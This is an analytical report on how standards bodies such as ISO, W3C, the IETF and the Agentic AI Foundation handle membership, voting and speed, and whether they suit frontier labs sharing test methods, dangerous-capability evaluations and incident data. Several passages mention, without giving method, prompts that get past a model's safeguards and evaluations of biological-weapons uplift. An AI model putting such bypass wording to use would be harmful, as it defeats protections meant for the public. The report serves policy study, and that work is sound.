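# What standards-body governance offers, and fails to offer, safety cooperation among frontier AI labs

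## Standards bodies and what AI labs would need from one

A technical standard is a document that sets common rules for a product, process or measurement, so that firms can rely on the same rules even if they have never dealt with each other. Standards specify, for example, the dimensions of a shipping container and how a laptop joins a Wi-Fi network. Most are voluntary. The World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, the treaty on how countries may use standards, defines a standard as a document with which compliance is "not mandatory" and uses "technical regulation" for rules that firms must follow. The distinction is less sharp in practice, because governments can adopt a voluntary standard into law, as Kerry noted in *Small yards, big tents* (2024).

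Standards bodies draft and adopt standards, and employees of competing companies do much of the drafting. These bodies are of interest for artificial intelligence because the frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, compete hard for customers and staff but face some of the same dangers. A standards body is one of the few settings in which rivals routinely meet under written rules.

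### Why rivals write standards together

*Strategies for Harmonizing Fragmented AI Ethics Frameworks, Standards, and Regulations* (Schiff, 2026) cites a 2010 count of over 250 technical standards involved in the design of a single laptop, and the true total is probably much higher. A manufacturer that ignored them would save a little effort, but its laptop couldn't connect to anything else. *Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) calls these network standards. Each firm that adopts one makes it more valuable to the others. In game theory, this is a coordination game. Firms may disagree over which version to choose, since one of them may gain more from it than the others, but once they have chosen, no firm benefits from leaving and nobody has to police the result.

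Pollution limits work differently because the harm from a factory's waste falls on its neighbours. Each firm does better by ignoring the limit whatever the others do, even if all of them end up worse off when everyone ignores it. Cihon called standards meant to solve this kind of prisoner's dilemma "enforced standards", because somebody has to check on the firms and reward or punish them.

Such checking happens on a large scale. ISO 14001, a standard for how a company manages its effect on the environment, had over 360,000 certificates in 171 countries in 2017, although the full process could cost a firm more than $100,000 per facility. Companies paid because the certificate, which depends on regular outside audits, improved their standing with environmental regulators. Cihon acknowledged that the standard had not solved the larger environmental problems. It is also what Schiff calls a process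 standard, which prescribes steps for an organisation to follow, whereas an outcome standard sets a level of performance to reach. A company can therefore follow every step and still pollute heavily.

### Three kinds of body

Formal standards organisations are recognised bodies that adopt standards by a set procedure, mostly through national members. The usual example is the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which set the container dimensions. Its members are national standards bodies, some part of government and others independent. ISO and the IEC, a sister organisation for electrical technology, run a joint committee on AI. By Kerry's count, the committee had issued 17 standards and reports by March 2024 and had 27 more in progress.

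Under ISO's process, a standard starts as a proposal to a technical committee, the expert group that drafts standards in one field, and the committee's national members vote on whether to take it up. If they agree, a working group writes successive drafts until its members reach consensus, acting, at least on paper, as independent experts rather than national delegates. The draft then goes to the parent committee for comment, a stage that ISO (2020) marks as optional. Next, every national body can comment and vote on the draft, a final yes-or-no ballot follows, and the secretariat publishes the text. Standards bodies generally review their standards at least every five years, but AI Standards Hub's *Standards at a glance* warns that AI standards will probably need revising more often.

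A consortium is a private association in which companies and others write standards directly, with no national bodies in between. One example is the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains the standards behind web pages. Work there starts less formally, with people suggesting an idea in a discussion group or at a workshop. W3C's staff and members then draw up a charter for a working group, which begins once the members have reviewed the charter and support it, according to W3C's *Relation of Process Document to Patent Policy and Other Policies* (2023). The group publishes a first draft and revises it until the text is ready to become a Candidate Recommendation. As Daoust (2025) shows in *Process 2025*, the group decides when to publish the first draft and when to move to Candidate Recommendation, and the staff must approve both decisions. Representatives of the member organisations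 review the candidate, and if it passes, W3C issues it as a Recommendation, its word for a finished standard. W3C removed another step before the end of the process in August 2025 to cut administration (W3C, 2025).

Open-source foundations mostly oversee code rather than write standards. They are non-profits that hold the assets of shared software projects and set their governance. The Linux Foundation is the best known, and its projects include PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to build AI models. A contributor posts a change to the code, the project's maintainers discuss it in the open and accept or refuse it, and an accepted change goes out with the next release. If enough people use the software, it becomes a standard by habit. Cihon counted PyTorch and its rival TensorFlow as standards in this sense, but added that the groups behind such software have no experience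 of monitoring and enforcing a standard around the world.

US policy classifies standards bodies by how they work, not by which of these families they belong to. In *Circular No. A-119*, the Office of Management and Budget directs federal agencies to use standards from "voluntary consensus" bodies in place of the government's own, unless that would be unlawful or impractical. To qualify, a body must be open to interested parties, let no single interest dominate, follow due process, hear appeals, and decide by consensus, meaning general agreement but not necessarily unanimity. A formal organisation or a consortium can meet these criteria, but a closed group of three companies would struggle to. The circular also excludes institutional codes of ethics from its definition of a standard, so a lab's published principles do not count as one.

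### The 2019 case for AI standards

In an April 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group that has since closed, Cihon argued that standards bodies could help rival AI labs trust each other. He wanted labs to work through existing international bodies, chiefly ISO and the engineers' association IEEE, before anyone created a new one.

He argued, roughly, that competing labs struggle to trust each other because they cannot see into each other's work. Full openness would let them, but publishing advanced systems could be dangerous, and in future even open reporting of what a lab's models can do might be. In his view, a public commitment to a specific standard is a middle course that gives other labs partial information about how the committed lab works without exposing the work itself. A modest first agreement, on definitions or measurements, could then support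 larger ones, as the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer prepared the way for the Montreal Protocol. The Future of Humanity Institute added in its own summary that labs could share "threats and mitigation strategies while avoiding possible racing incentives".

Cihon did not expect this to happen by itself. Firms adopt standards that bring them customers or cut their costs, so they have less reason to adopt a standard the further it is from any sale. Customers do not see basic research, and he thought an enforced safety standard for it was unlikely to appear without a concerted effort by the AI community. He also observed that the leading organisations that shared his concerns were "conspicuously absent" from the committees then at work.

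The argument seems sound, but a public commitment builds trust only if somebody checks that the lab is keeping it. ISO 14001, the precedent with the most checking, relies on auditors who examine how a company manages itself, and it does not require competitors to share secrets with each other.

According to The Straits Times article *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), OpenAI confirmed in September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body. The confirmation came amid resignations and public warnings by AI researchers and a call from Anthropic's chief executive for slower development. The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies hope to launch the body, without government oversight, by early 2027 at the latest. Its tentative name is the Standards Authority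 for Frontier AI (SAFA).

### Three tasks that go by one name

People who want "standards" for AI safety often want different things. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes a consensus that standards matter for frontier AI, but a lack of clarity about what the word means. The labs' plan grew out of a proposal by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. The Future of Humanity Institute's version had labs sharing information about threats. A member of an ISO committee would think first of drafting a document.

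"Safety cooperation" covers at least three tasks: writing a common test method, running dangerous-capability evaluations and sharing the results, and pooling incident data. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could seriously help someone cause harm, such as through biological weapons or cyberattacks, or could cause such harm itself. Incident data are records of harmful or near-harmful events involving AI systems, including security flaws, misuse and model actions that nobody intended.

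Several labs might want to know whether a new model would help an amateur make a biological weapon. The test method can be an ordinary document, since its contents would not help anyone make a weapon. It might require testers to compare people who have the model with people who have only a search engine. It might also specify how many people take part, what training they have, whether the lab first removes the safeguards that make the model refuse dangerous requests, and how independent graders score the work.

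A document that describes a test method belongs in a standards body, and *Circular No. A-119* includes "test methods" in its definition of a standard. A code of good practice annexed to the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* sets out the usual procedure, and standards bodies may choose to accept it. Under the code, a body allows at least 60 days for comments on a draft, gives a copy to any interested party who asks, and publishes the adopted standard promptly. This openness suits a test method because outsiders can find its flaws and labs that never joined the body can use it.

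The circular and the trade agreement both put running a test under a separate heading, conformity assessment, which means showing that a product or process meets specified requirements. Strictly speaking, a capability test counts as conformity assessment only once there is a limit that the model must stay below, and labs might well share results before they agree on any limit.

Either way, someone has to write questions about real pathogens and a correct answer to each, and the answer key may come close to being a manual. Publishing even the questions would spoil the test, because developers could train their models on them, so testers keep them secret in a held-back test set. The results are sensitive too. A table showing which model can talk a novice through the hardest step would help an attacker choose a model and reveal to competitors how far an unreleased product has come. Cihon raised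 this danger of open reporting in general terms in 2019.

Suppose the model is on sale and a user does get such help from it. The lab's record of the incident would contain the wording that got past the safeguards, the model's reply, and probably some information about the user. Other labs need the wording quickly because the same trick may work on their own models, but a would-be imitator could also use it. The record may also embarrass the lab or help someone sue it. Removing the sensitive parts is only a partial solution, because the details that make the record dangerous are often the ones other labs need to fix the weakness.

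A standards body could still help by publishing the blank form on which labs report incidents, since *Circular No. A-119* counts formats for exchanging information as standards. Labs would have to send the completed forms through a private channel, such as the Frontier Model Forum, the non-profit through which leading developers have shared safety information since 2023.

Incentives differ between the tasks too. A common test method is mostly a network standard, because each lab avoids having to invent its own and the results become comparable. Running an expensive test that may delay a launch, or admitting a failure to a rival, looks much more like the pollution case, because each lab gains when the others do it but would rather not do it itself.

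### What to ask of any arrangement

An arrangement that works well for developing a test method may be useless for sharing test results or incident data. Six questions help identify which of these tasks a given body could take on.

- Can it admit the firms that matter? Tests that only three US companies run reveal nothing about a fourth company's model. Every extra member, on the other hand, is one more place from which a secret can leak.
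- Can it decide in time? A review every five years suits shipping containers. A working method for getting past a model's safeguards calls for an answer in days.
- Can it protect hazardous and commercial information? Openness is a condition of recognition under the US circular, while a held-back test set is worthless once it is public, so it is hard to see one procedure serving for both.
- Can it stay lawful? Competitors who exchange information about unreleased products, or agree to delay them, are doing the kind of thing that antitrust law exists to police. The chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere has already accused the dominant US labs of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reported.
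- Can it resist capture, the state in which a body serves some of its members or funders instead of its stated purpose? Schiff describes the technical bodies to which legislators now leave much of AI policy as relatively opaque and sometimes captured. Hassabis expected most of the money for his testing organisation to come from industry.
- Can it make its members comply? For a network standard this hardly matters. For costly tests and embarrassing disclosures it may matter more than anything else on the list, and most AI standards are voluntary, which is why Schiff reports persistent fears that firms will comply selectively.

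## Who may join and what a seat costs

Whether a frontier lab can join a standards body depends first on whether the body's members are people, companies or countries. Fees matter less, since even the most expensive seat costs a trivial amount for a frontier lab. But what the fee buys varies a lot, and some bodies give the largest payers powers that nobody else can have.

### People, companies and countries

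The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's basic protocols, has no formal membership. Anyone can subscribe to a working group's mailing list and argue about a draft, and participants speak for themselves rather than for their employers. The main charge is a registration fee for meetings. The IETF can suspend a person who keeps disrupting a list, but it can't expel a company such as Google, because companies aren't members.

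A lab cannot join ISO or IEC itself, because they admit one national body per country. It has to work through its country's body, such as the American National Standards Institute, and win over the other participants. A multinational can do this in several countries at once through its subsidiaries, but a start-up can't. Chinese companies take the same route, through a national body that is a government agency. *Standards Development Organisations in an era of strategic competition* (Barrett, 2024) found that China had become the most active participant across ISO and IEC, and attributed most of this rise to the growth of China's economy and its output of new technology.

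The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) admits companies directly, along with governments, universities and research institutes. European organisations can become full members, and those from elsewhere can become associate members. ETSI's general assembly decides on applications. Companies pay according to their turnover.

Any organisation may join W3C. A US company with revenue of at least $1 billion pays $77,000 a year, a US non-profit $7,900 and a very small new member $2,250, according to a W3C fee table dated July 2024. The sample fees for April 2026 in W3C's *Membership Fees* match that table. Dues cover well over half of W3C's operating costs, so it needs its large members. But each member appoints one representative to the Advisory Committee, whatever it pays.

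OASIS Open, a consortium that publishes document and security formats, sells three levels of membership. Its *Join a Technical Committee* page lists the cheapest at $13,500 a year for a company with 500 or more employees and the most expensive at $70,000. Both carry the same rights to sit on technical committees, vote on standards and run for the board. The extra $56,500 mostly buys publicity. A person whose employer can't join may qualify for an individual membership, which cost $475 in 2025 and carries no vote on finished standards or in board elections. Non-members can't sit in on committee meetings.

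These bodies rarely have grounds to reject an applicant, and they can expel members mostly for unpaid fees and bad behaviour. Under a draft of W3C's *Member Agreement*, the board can remove a member that falls out of good standing and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time. W3C can also decline to renew a membership with six months' notice, and the clause does not require a reason. Its chief executive can suspend an individual who keeps breaking the code of conduct after a warning. Even then, W3C's *Guidelines to suspend or remove participants from groups* forbids blocking anyone from public information, such as mailing-list posts and minutes.

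None of these bodies requires applicants to show that they can keep information confidential. The bodies have little reason to, since nearly everything they produce is meant for publication. Expelling a member for a leak would be a poor remedy, because the member would keep whatever it had already read.

### The Agentic AI Foundation in numbers

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI already sit together on the governing board of one such organisation, the Agentic AI Foundation. The Linux Foundation set it up in December 2025 to look after shared software and protocols for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as web browsers and databases. It named 49 members at launch (Agentic AI Foundation, 2025). Eight joined at the top level, platinum: the three labs, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, the payments company Block, Bloomberg and Cloudflare.

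The Agentic AI Foundation lists platinum membership at $350,000 and gold at $200,000. Silver members pay between $5,000 and $75,000 a year, depending on how many people their ultimate parent company employs. It's FOSS's *Linux Foundation Launches Agentic AI Foundation with Industry-Wide Support* reported the same platinum and gold prices but gave a flat $10,000 for silver. Members must also belong to the Linux Foundation, which can add as much as $20,000 for companies that haven't already joined. Approved non-profits, universities and government bodies can join free as non-voting associates.

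| Level | Members at launch | Yearly dues each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platinum | 8 | $350,000 | $2.8 million |
| Gold | 18 | $200,000 | $3.6 million |
| Silver | 23 | $5,000 to $75,000 | $0.1 million to $1.7 million |

Platinum members therefore made up 16% of the membership. At list prices, they contributed 43% of the dues if silver members all paid the minimum and 34% if they all paid the maximum. Most silver members were small software companies, with a few larger ones such as Uber, so the platinum members' share was probably about 42%.

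The gold members paid more in total than the platinum members but have much less say. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* page, each platinum member has a guaranteed seat on the governing board, while the gold members elect one representative to a seat they share. Nalley (2026) adds in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* that the board appointed a technical committee, which reviews proposals for new projects and has one representative from each platinum member. A company can't buy a platinum membership today because the foundation caps them at eight and all eight are taken. Guaranteed seats can help companies gain control, although these eight don't all want the same things. Bloomberg, for example, takes part mainly as a user of the technology.

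The Agentic AI Foundation had 146 members by late February (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026), 190 by mid-May (Linux Foundation, *Agentic AI Foundation Adds 43 New Members*, 2026) and 305 by late October (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026). The eight platinum companies kept all eight seats, though they had shrunk to 4% of the membership by May and under 3% by October. Their share of the dues also fell, to roughly a quarter by February if silver members paid $10,000 on average.

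An AI company would easily pass the entry test. Under the Linux Foundation's *Bylaws* (2024), the executive director or a delegate admits companies that make, use, sell or support open-source technology. On paper, though, a majority of the foundation's directors can expel a member "for any reason" after 15 days' notice and a chance to be heard, and the bylaws rule out court review. A company expelled this way would presumably lose its place in the Agentic AI Foundation as well.

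### What the labs do there

The foundation's best-known project is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. It gives AI models a common way to connect to outside tools and data, so a company can build one connection to its database and use it with Claude, ChatGPT or Gemini. OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a convention for the file where programmers leave instructions for coding agents. Block contributed goose, a program for building and running agents.

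The labs do write specifications together. In January 2026 they released MCP Apps, an extension that lets tools show forms and charts inside a conversation. It drew on earlier work by OpenAI and by volunteers, and both ChatGPT and Claude adopted it. Nalley, who chairs the foundation's board, credits the collaboration to MCP's move to neutral governance. That seems to give the move too much credit, since OpenAI and Anthropic published a joint proposal for the extension in November 2025, before the foundation existed.

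By October 2026 the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) hosted ten projects. The new ones included Anthropic's format for packaging skills that agents can load and OpenAI's common interface for sending requests to different companies' models. Two others come closer to safety testing. Hugging Face's OpenEnv standardises the simulated environments in which developers train and evaluate agents, and Alibaba's OpenSandbox provides enclosed places to run them.

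A lab could run a dangerous-capability evaluation with either tool, but none of the ten projects is such an evaluation or a channel for incident data. The foundation has a working group on security and privacy, and MCP's maintainers have been working publicly on a weakness that lets attackers trick users into granting access. This is useful safety work, but fixing a flaw in shared code, which every member wants, is different from telling competitors about a flaw in one's own unreleased model.

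We would expect all of this from network standards. OpenAI gains when Anthropic's customers use the same protocol, and neither company has to reveal how its models work or delay a launch. The foundation's growth is good evidence that the labs can cooperate when each of them benefits, but it is little evidence of whether they would share test results that might help a competitor.

### The Coalition for Secure AI

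The Coalition for Secure AI, which is closer in subject, began in July 2024 as a project hosted by OASIS Open. Its founding sponsors included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and Cohere. Its members write guidance and tools for protecting AI systems against attacks such as theft of a model, tampering with its training data, and malicious instructions hidden in its input text.

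OASIS prices such projects differently from the Agentic AI Foundation. Under the standard terms in OASIS Open's *Join an Open Project*, a sponsor with 2,000 or more employees pays $31,500 a year and one with fewer than ten pays $2,600. A premier sponsorship costs $70,000. Every sponsor can take a voting seat on the project's governing board, so a company with fewer than ten employees can have a vote on the same board as Google for less than 1% of the price of a platinum seat at the Agentic AI Foundation. Anyone who signs a licence agreement covering their contributions can join the technical work for free.

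Those terms make the coalition easier to join and harder for a few companies to dominate, but they haven't helped it take on the more difficult tasks. The founders excluded malware generation and other questions about the content that models produce, so the coalition protects AI systems from attackers but doesn't test how much those systems could help an attacker. A lab with a worrying result from a biological-weapons test would have no reason to take it to the coalition.

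When the three labs began planning SAFA, they already met in both bodies and in the Frontier Model Forum. Getting them to join the same body was fairly easy, and neither the foundation nor the coalition has had to decide whom to trust with a dangerous secret.

### Open or closed

A company with fewer than 100 employees can join the Agentic AI Foundation for $10,000, including its Linux Foundation dues, and the entry rules don't guarantee that any member has decent security. If the foundation started to circulate incident data, a working method for getting past a model's safeguards would reach some 300 organisations. At the Coalition for Secure AI, it might reach people who had paid nothing.

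A standards body that restricts membership gives up several benefits of openness. US policy recognizes a group as a voluntary consensus body only if it is open. Open membership also makes a group of competitors look less like a cartel, because a rival that dislikes the rules can join and argue against them. And outsiders have better grounds to accept a test method if their own experts could have objected to it.

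A closed group protects information better than an open one. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, admits only companies that develop frontier models and meet its other criteria. The drawbacks of closed membership depend on who is excluded.

Smaller rivals are the simplest case. People who want to misuse a model will go to whichever company hasn't yet heard about a trick that works. The members could send outsiders a delayed or edited warning, which would help, but the members would still decide how long their competitors stay exposed.

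Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can make only limited use of much incident data, because people who have the weights can strip out the safeguards and the developers can't recall the copies. But dangerous-capability evaluations matter more for these developers than for any others, because they can't undo a release. Publishing a model's weights also doesn't make a company worse at keeping test questions secret. Excluding these developers from testing because they believe in openness would be a mistake.

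Chinese labs are the hardest case, partly because American companies cannot decide alone whether to admit them. Without Chinese labs, the shared tests would not cover some of the world's most capable models. But admitting them would mean sending details of American models' weaknesses to companies under the jurisdiction of a strategic rival, and Chinese labs would have the same worry about sharing theirs.

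A middle option between admitting anyone who pays and admitting only those the founders invite is to admit any company that meets published conditions, such as an outside audit of its security. This would be easier to defend than selection by invitation. But the conditions would still exclude small companies that can't afford the security, and the founders would probably write them to suit themselves. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have not yet decided who else may join SAFA.

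### When governments limit who takes part

In May 2019 the US Commerce Department put the Chinese telecommunications company Huawei on its Entity List. Companies then needed a licence to send Huawei any technology covered by US export rules. The order contained no exemption for standards work, and standards bodies had to guess what it meant for them.

IEEE, whose standards include the technical basis of Wi-Fi, interpreted the unclear rules cautiously. Late that month it told its journals not to use Huawei employees as editors or peer reviewers, although it said they could still attend its standards meetings. Chinese scientists protested, and a professor at Peking University resigned from the boards of IEEE journals. Within days the Commerce Department clarified the rules and IEEE lifted the restriction. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group that certifies Wi-Fi products, also briefly restricted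 Huawei's participation.

The confusion lasted longer inside American companies. An engineer who explained a technical point in a meeting that Huawei attended might have been making an illegal export, so some companies told their staff to say less or stay away. This weakened the American side of the discussion without affecting Huawei's. In June 2020 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let companies share less-sensitive technology with Huawei for standards work without a licence. In September 2022 it extended the exemption to other organisations on the list. In 2024 Barrett still recommended that governments tell technical experts more clearly what they may discuss about technologies with military uses.

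Consortia account for the same risk in their contracts. W3C's draft *Member Agreement* makes W3C's obligations depend on compliance with US export law and states that W3C can't guarantee a member any licence it might need.

Huawei joined the Agentic AI Foundation as a gold member in February 2026, and the US Army joined as an associate three months later. Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, and NIST, the US standards agency, joined in October. They can all belong to the foundation because its members work on code and specifications that anyone can read, and US export rules generally don't apply to published information.

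Private safety information would not get the same treatment. The 2022 exemption covers work on a standard that the participants intend to publish, so drafting a common test method should qualify, but a held-back test set or a confidential report on how a model had failed might not. The exemption also excludes technology that the US controls because of its possible use in biological weapons, which some of the test questions would concern. A lab that wanted to share such material with a body that included Huawei would have to check each item against the export rules, and its lawyers might well advise it to send nothing.

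## How decisions are made and how long they take

Most standards bodies try to reach agreement without a vote. A chair calls one when discussion stalls or when the rules require a ballot. The voting threshold matters even when no vote is held, because a member that could block a proposal can ask for more in the discussion than one that couldn't. Frontier labs also have to consider speed, because a body that needs three years to agree on a test may finish after the models the test was meant for have gone out of use.

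### Thresholds and appeals

Only national bodies vote at ISO and IEC. Under the ISO/IEC directives (2026), a technical committee takes up a new project if two-thirds of the participating members who vote are in favour and at least four or five of them, depending on the committee's size, promise to send experts. A full draft later passes only if at least two-thirds of the participating members' votes are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and votes against without technical reasons don't count.

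Between these ballots, the chair judges whether the committee has reached consensus. Members who keep objecting have a right to a hearing, but under the directives sustained opposition is "not akin to a right to veto". A national body can appeal within eight weeks, and the appeal can go as high as the council board of ISO or IEC. An appeal over a draft is allowed only if it raises a question of principle or the draft could harm the organisation's reputation. Work continues during the appeal, up to and including the final ballot. A lab cannot appeal directly and would have to persuade its national body to do so.

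ETSI, the European telecommunications body, gives large companies more votes than small ones. A company with over €8 billion in turnover from electronic communications has 29 votes, while a university or small business has three (ETSI, 2026). A proposal in a technical group needs 71% of the weighted votes cast. If it falls short, ETSI recounts using only the votes of its full members, which are mostly European, so associate members from elsewhere can't block a proposal that the full members support. For formal European Standards, countries vote instead, with 29 votes for Germany and three for Malta.

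ETSI members can appeal a technical group's decision to the board or the general assembly, and a chair's ruling stands until the board overturns it. A member that wants to sue must first exhaust these appeals, and it pays ETSI's reasonable legal costs unless it wins.

3GPP, the partnership of regional bodies that writes the standards for mobile networks, has the same 71% threshold, but its *Third Generation Partnership Project Working Procedures* (2024) give each voting member one vote regardless of size. Large companies can enrol several subsidiaries, so the rules cap a corporate group at 16 votes in a ballot, and at eight through any one regional body. Members can appeal to the partnership's coordination group against a chair's ruling on a vote.

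The IETF's working groups decide by "rough consensus" rather than by voting. The chairs judge whether a group has reached it, sometimes by asking people in a meeting to hum for or against an idea. The IETF's 1998 guidelines for working groups set no percentage, although they rule out 51% as too low. Pete Resnick's guide *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (2014) explains that a group has rough consensus once it has addressed every objection, even if it hasn't accommodated them all. A hundred supporters therefore can't outvote five people who have found a technical flaw. Someone who thinks the chairs got it wrong can appeal to the area director who supervises the group, then to the IETF's steering group, and then to the Internet Architecture Board.

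W3C groups also work by consensus, but a dissenter can file a Formal Objection to any decision, even one with broad support. The staff first look for a solution that nobody opposes. If they fail, a council drawn mainly from two standing committees, the Advisory Board and the Technical Architecture Group, must overrule or sustain the objection. W3C lists one case in which a council overruled an objection to citing an ISO/IEC standard in a specification for digital credentials. In another, a council upheld an objection in a dispute over declaring a standard for device vibration obsolete. Objectors can at least cause delay. In W3C's *Minutes* (2025) of a February meeting, a participant called the council process "expensive".

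Linux Foundation projects split the work between a governing board, which handles money and strategy, and a technical committee. The Agentic AI Foundation's technical committee sets the requirements for new projects, and Nalley reports that anyone can watch its meetings. Each project has its own rules for accepting code changes. Linux Foundation charters commonly let the board decide by simple majority and require a two-thirds vote to amend the charter. Technical committees often avoid formal votes. Under the *TSC Voting Process* of the Zephyr Project, which develops an operating system for small devices, a motion passes if nobody objects, and a single objection sends it to an email vote.

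Anyone who loses an argument in an open-source project can also copy the code and develop a separate version. That right protects software users from bad decisions, but it works poorly in a safety dispute. If two labs leave to follow a laxer version of a safety test, the remaining members lose the common standard they wanted.

### Two labs against 24 members

Suppose a standards body has 26 members, of which six are frontier labs and 20 are universities, auditors and small AI companies. Someone proposes lowering the score on a biological-weapons test at which a model needs extra safeguards. Two of the labs vote against the proposal, and the other 24 members vote for it.

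| Rule | Result | Smallest group that could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds in favour and no more than a quarter against, as at ISO/IEC | Passes with 92% | Any seven members |
| 71% of weighted votes, as at ETSI | Passes with 75% | Three labs, or two labs and four small members |
| Rough consensus, as at the IETF | Passes if the chair finds that the group has addressed the two labs' objections | No fixed number |
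| Unanimity | Fails | Any one member |

The six labs together have 23% of the votes, so under the ISO/IEC rule they would need one ally to stop the proposal. Under a plain two-thirds rule with no limit on votes against, they would need three.

The weighted result assumes that each of the six labs has the maximum 29 votes and each of the 20 other members has three. The two labs opposing the proposal then hold 58 of the 234 votes, or just under 25%. They need more than 29% to block it, so they narrowly fail. If 12 of the small members didn't vote, the two labs could block the proposal. If all six labs wanted a weaker threshold, their 174 votes, or 74%, would be enough to pass it even if every other member voted against it.

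Equal votes don't fully protect small members either. Under 3GPP's rules, the two labs would lose by 24 votes to two. But if each had enrolled eight subsidiaries, they would have 16 votes, and the proposal would get only 60% of the vote.

Under rough consensus, the reasons for an objection matter more than the number of objectors. If the two labs showed that the test gives high scores to harmless models, the group would have to address the problem before going ahead. If they complained only that the threshold would delay their products, the chair could note the complaint and move on. Nobody has a veto, but the chair has a lot of power, and six rival labs would struggle to find a chair they all trusted.

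Unanimity gives every member, including the smallest auditor, a veto, so the group can agree only on a threshold that its most reluctant member accepts.

A supermajority rule stops one or two labs from holding up everyone else, but the outvoted labs could ignore a voluntary standard. Their models might well be the ones that the stricter threshold was meant to catch. The majority therefore also needs a way to make them comply, or a threshold that they would accept anyway.

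### What 50 experts thought

Oxford researchers Roberts and Ziosi (2025) asked in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?* whether traditional standards bodies suit advanced AI. They interviewed 50 AI standards experts, deliberately chosen for their different interests: people who write standards at the traditional bodies, people who work for competing groups such as industry consortia, and people in government and business who use the standards. Standards-writers have a stake in the answer, and one interviewee remarked that to some of them "everything looks like a nail that needs to be hammered by the ISO".

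The researchers needed interviews because there is hardly any public data on who proposes, drafts or adopts a standard. To keep the subject manageable, they focused on standards for reducing harmful bias in large language models, and they did not claim that this case represents all AI standards.

Interviewees praised the traditional bodies for their reputation with governments and industry, their established procedures and their record of producing standards that people use. Many countries take part. The joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had 45 participating members and 25 observers, and one interviewee said the AI work was the most diverse standards process they had been involved in.

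Their doubts fell under four headings:

- **Adoption.** Few companies use the international AI standards. Industry groups and government AI safety institutes publish overlapping guidance, often faster and in closer contact with the labs, and interviewees felt overwhelmed by the number of options.
- **Values.** Technical committees are used to measurable properties, and fairness depends on moral and legal judgements that vary by country. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for detecting discrimination would be illegal to apply in Britain.
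- **Participation.** Civil society groups, smaller companies and poorer countries struggle to take part. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs over 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Several leading AI companies, including OpenAI, were largely absent too, apparently because they saw little reason to learn it.
- **Speed.** ISO standards take 18, 24 or 36 months to develop, and efforts to include more people have made the work slower. Some newcomers could attend only now and then, and they reopened questions that the group had nearly settled.

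Roberts and Ziosi concluded that the traditional bodies should keep to "trailing-edge" issues, where experts already largely agree, and write standards for processes and management. They thought faster organisations, such as industry consortia and AI safety institutes, should handle "leading-edge" technical detail. For example, an ISO standard might require a developer to evaluate a model at certain points, while a consortium would supply the benchmark and update it as models improved. They also wanted closer ties between the two kinds of organisation, partly to give companies fewer chances to pick the easiest rules.

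The advice seems sensible for dangerous-capability evaluations, though the study didn't examine them. People disagree less about whether a model should help someone make a biological weapon than about what counts as fair, so values should be a smaller problem. Speed is at least as serious a problem, because testers have to keep up with the models and the ways of getting past their safeguards.

### The European standards that came late

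The European Union has tried something close to this division of labour. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. The law states them in general terms and leaves the technical detail to standards from CEN and CENELEC, two European bodies whose members are national organisations. A company that follows the standards is presumed to comply with the corresponding parts of the law.

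The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to deliver the standards by the end of April 2025, but they missed that deadline. The first of the main drafts, on quality management, went out for public enquiry only at the end of October 2025, nine months before the high-risk requirements were due to apply. That month the two organisations adopted emergency measures. They gave six late drafts to small groups of experts and allowed any draft that passed the enquiry vote to skip the final ballot. Their new target for having the standards ready was the end of 2026.

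In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements, largely because the standards weren't ready. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to move the requirements for most high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from August 2027 to August 2028. Companies have more time to prepare, but job applicants and others the rules are meant to protect must wait up to 16 months longer.

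The delay casts some doubt on the Oxford advice, because Roberts and Ziosi would leave subjects like quality and risk management to traditional bodies. ISO and IEC had already published a management standard for AI in 2023, but an assessment that Roberts and Ziosi cite found that the international standards didn't cover everything the Act required. The European committee had to turn legal duties about safety and fundamental rights into technical requirements, and experts hadn't agreed on how to do that, even though quality and risk management can sound like settled subjects.

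The rest of the Act supports the advice better. The Commission appointed independent experts to write a code of practice for general-purpose models, including those of the frontier labs, instead of waiting for CEN and CENELEC. Companies, researchers and civil society gave input. Work began at the end of September 2024, and the code came out in July 2025, about two months late. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

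The code took nine months, which is fast compared with ISO. It was quicker partly because it didn't need approval in a ballot of national bodies, and partly because it leaves much of the detail to the companies. It calls for developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks and set their own risk thresholds, but it provides no common test. Europe has therefore shown that a smaller group can write rules for frontier models quickly, but not that such a group can get competing labs to agree on one threshold.

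### How fast the models change

METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) that AI time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR's tasks mostly involve software.

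If that rate continued, the time horizon would grow 32-fold during an 18-month standards project and about a thousandfold during a 36-month one. The second figure is doubtful, since few trends this steep last that long. The best models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models reached up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks. A committee that started work in March 2025 and took 20 months, a normal time for ISO, would have designed its test for very different models from the ones on sale when it finished.

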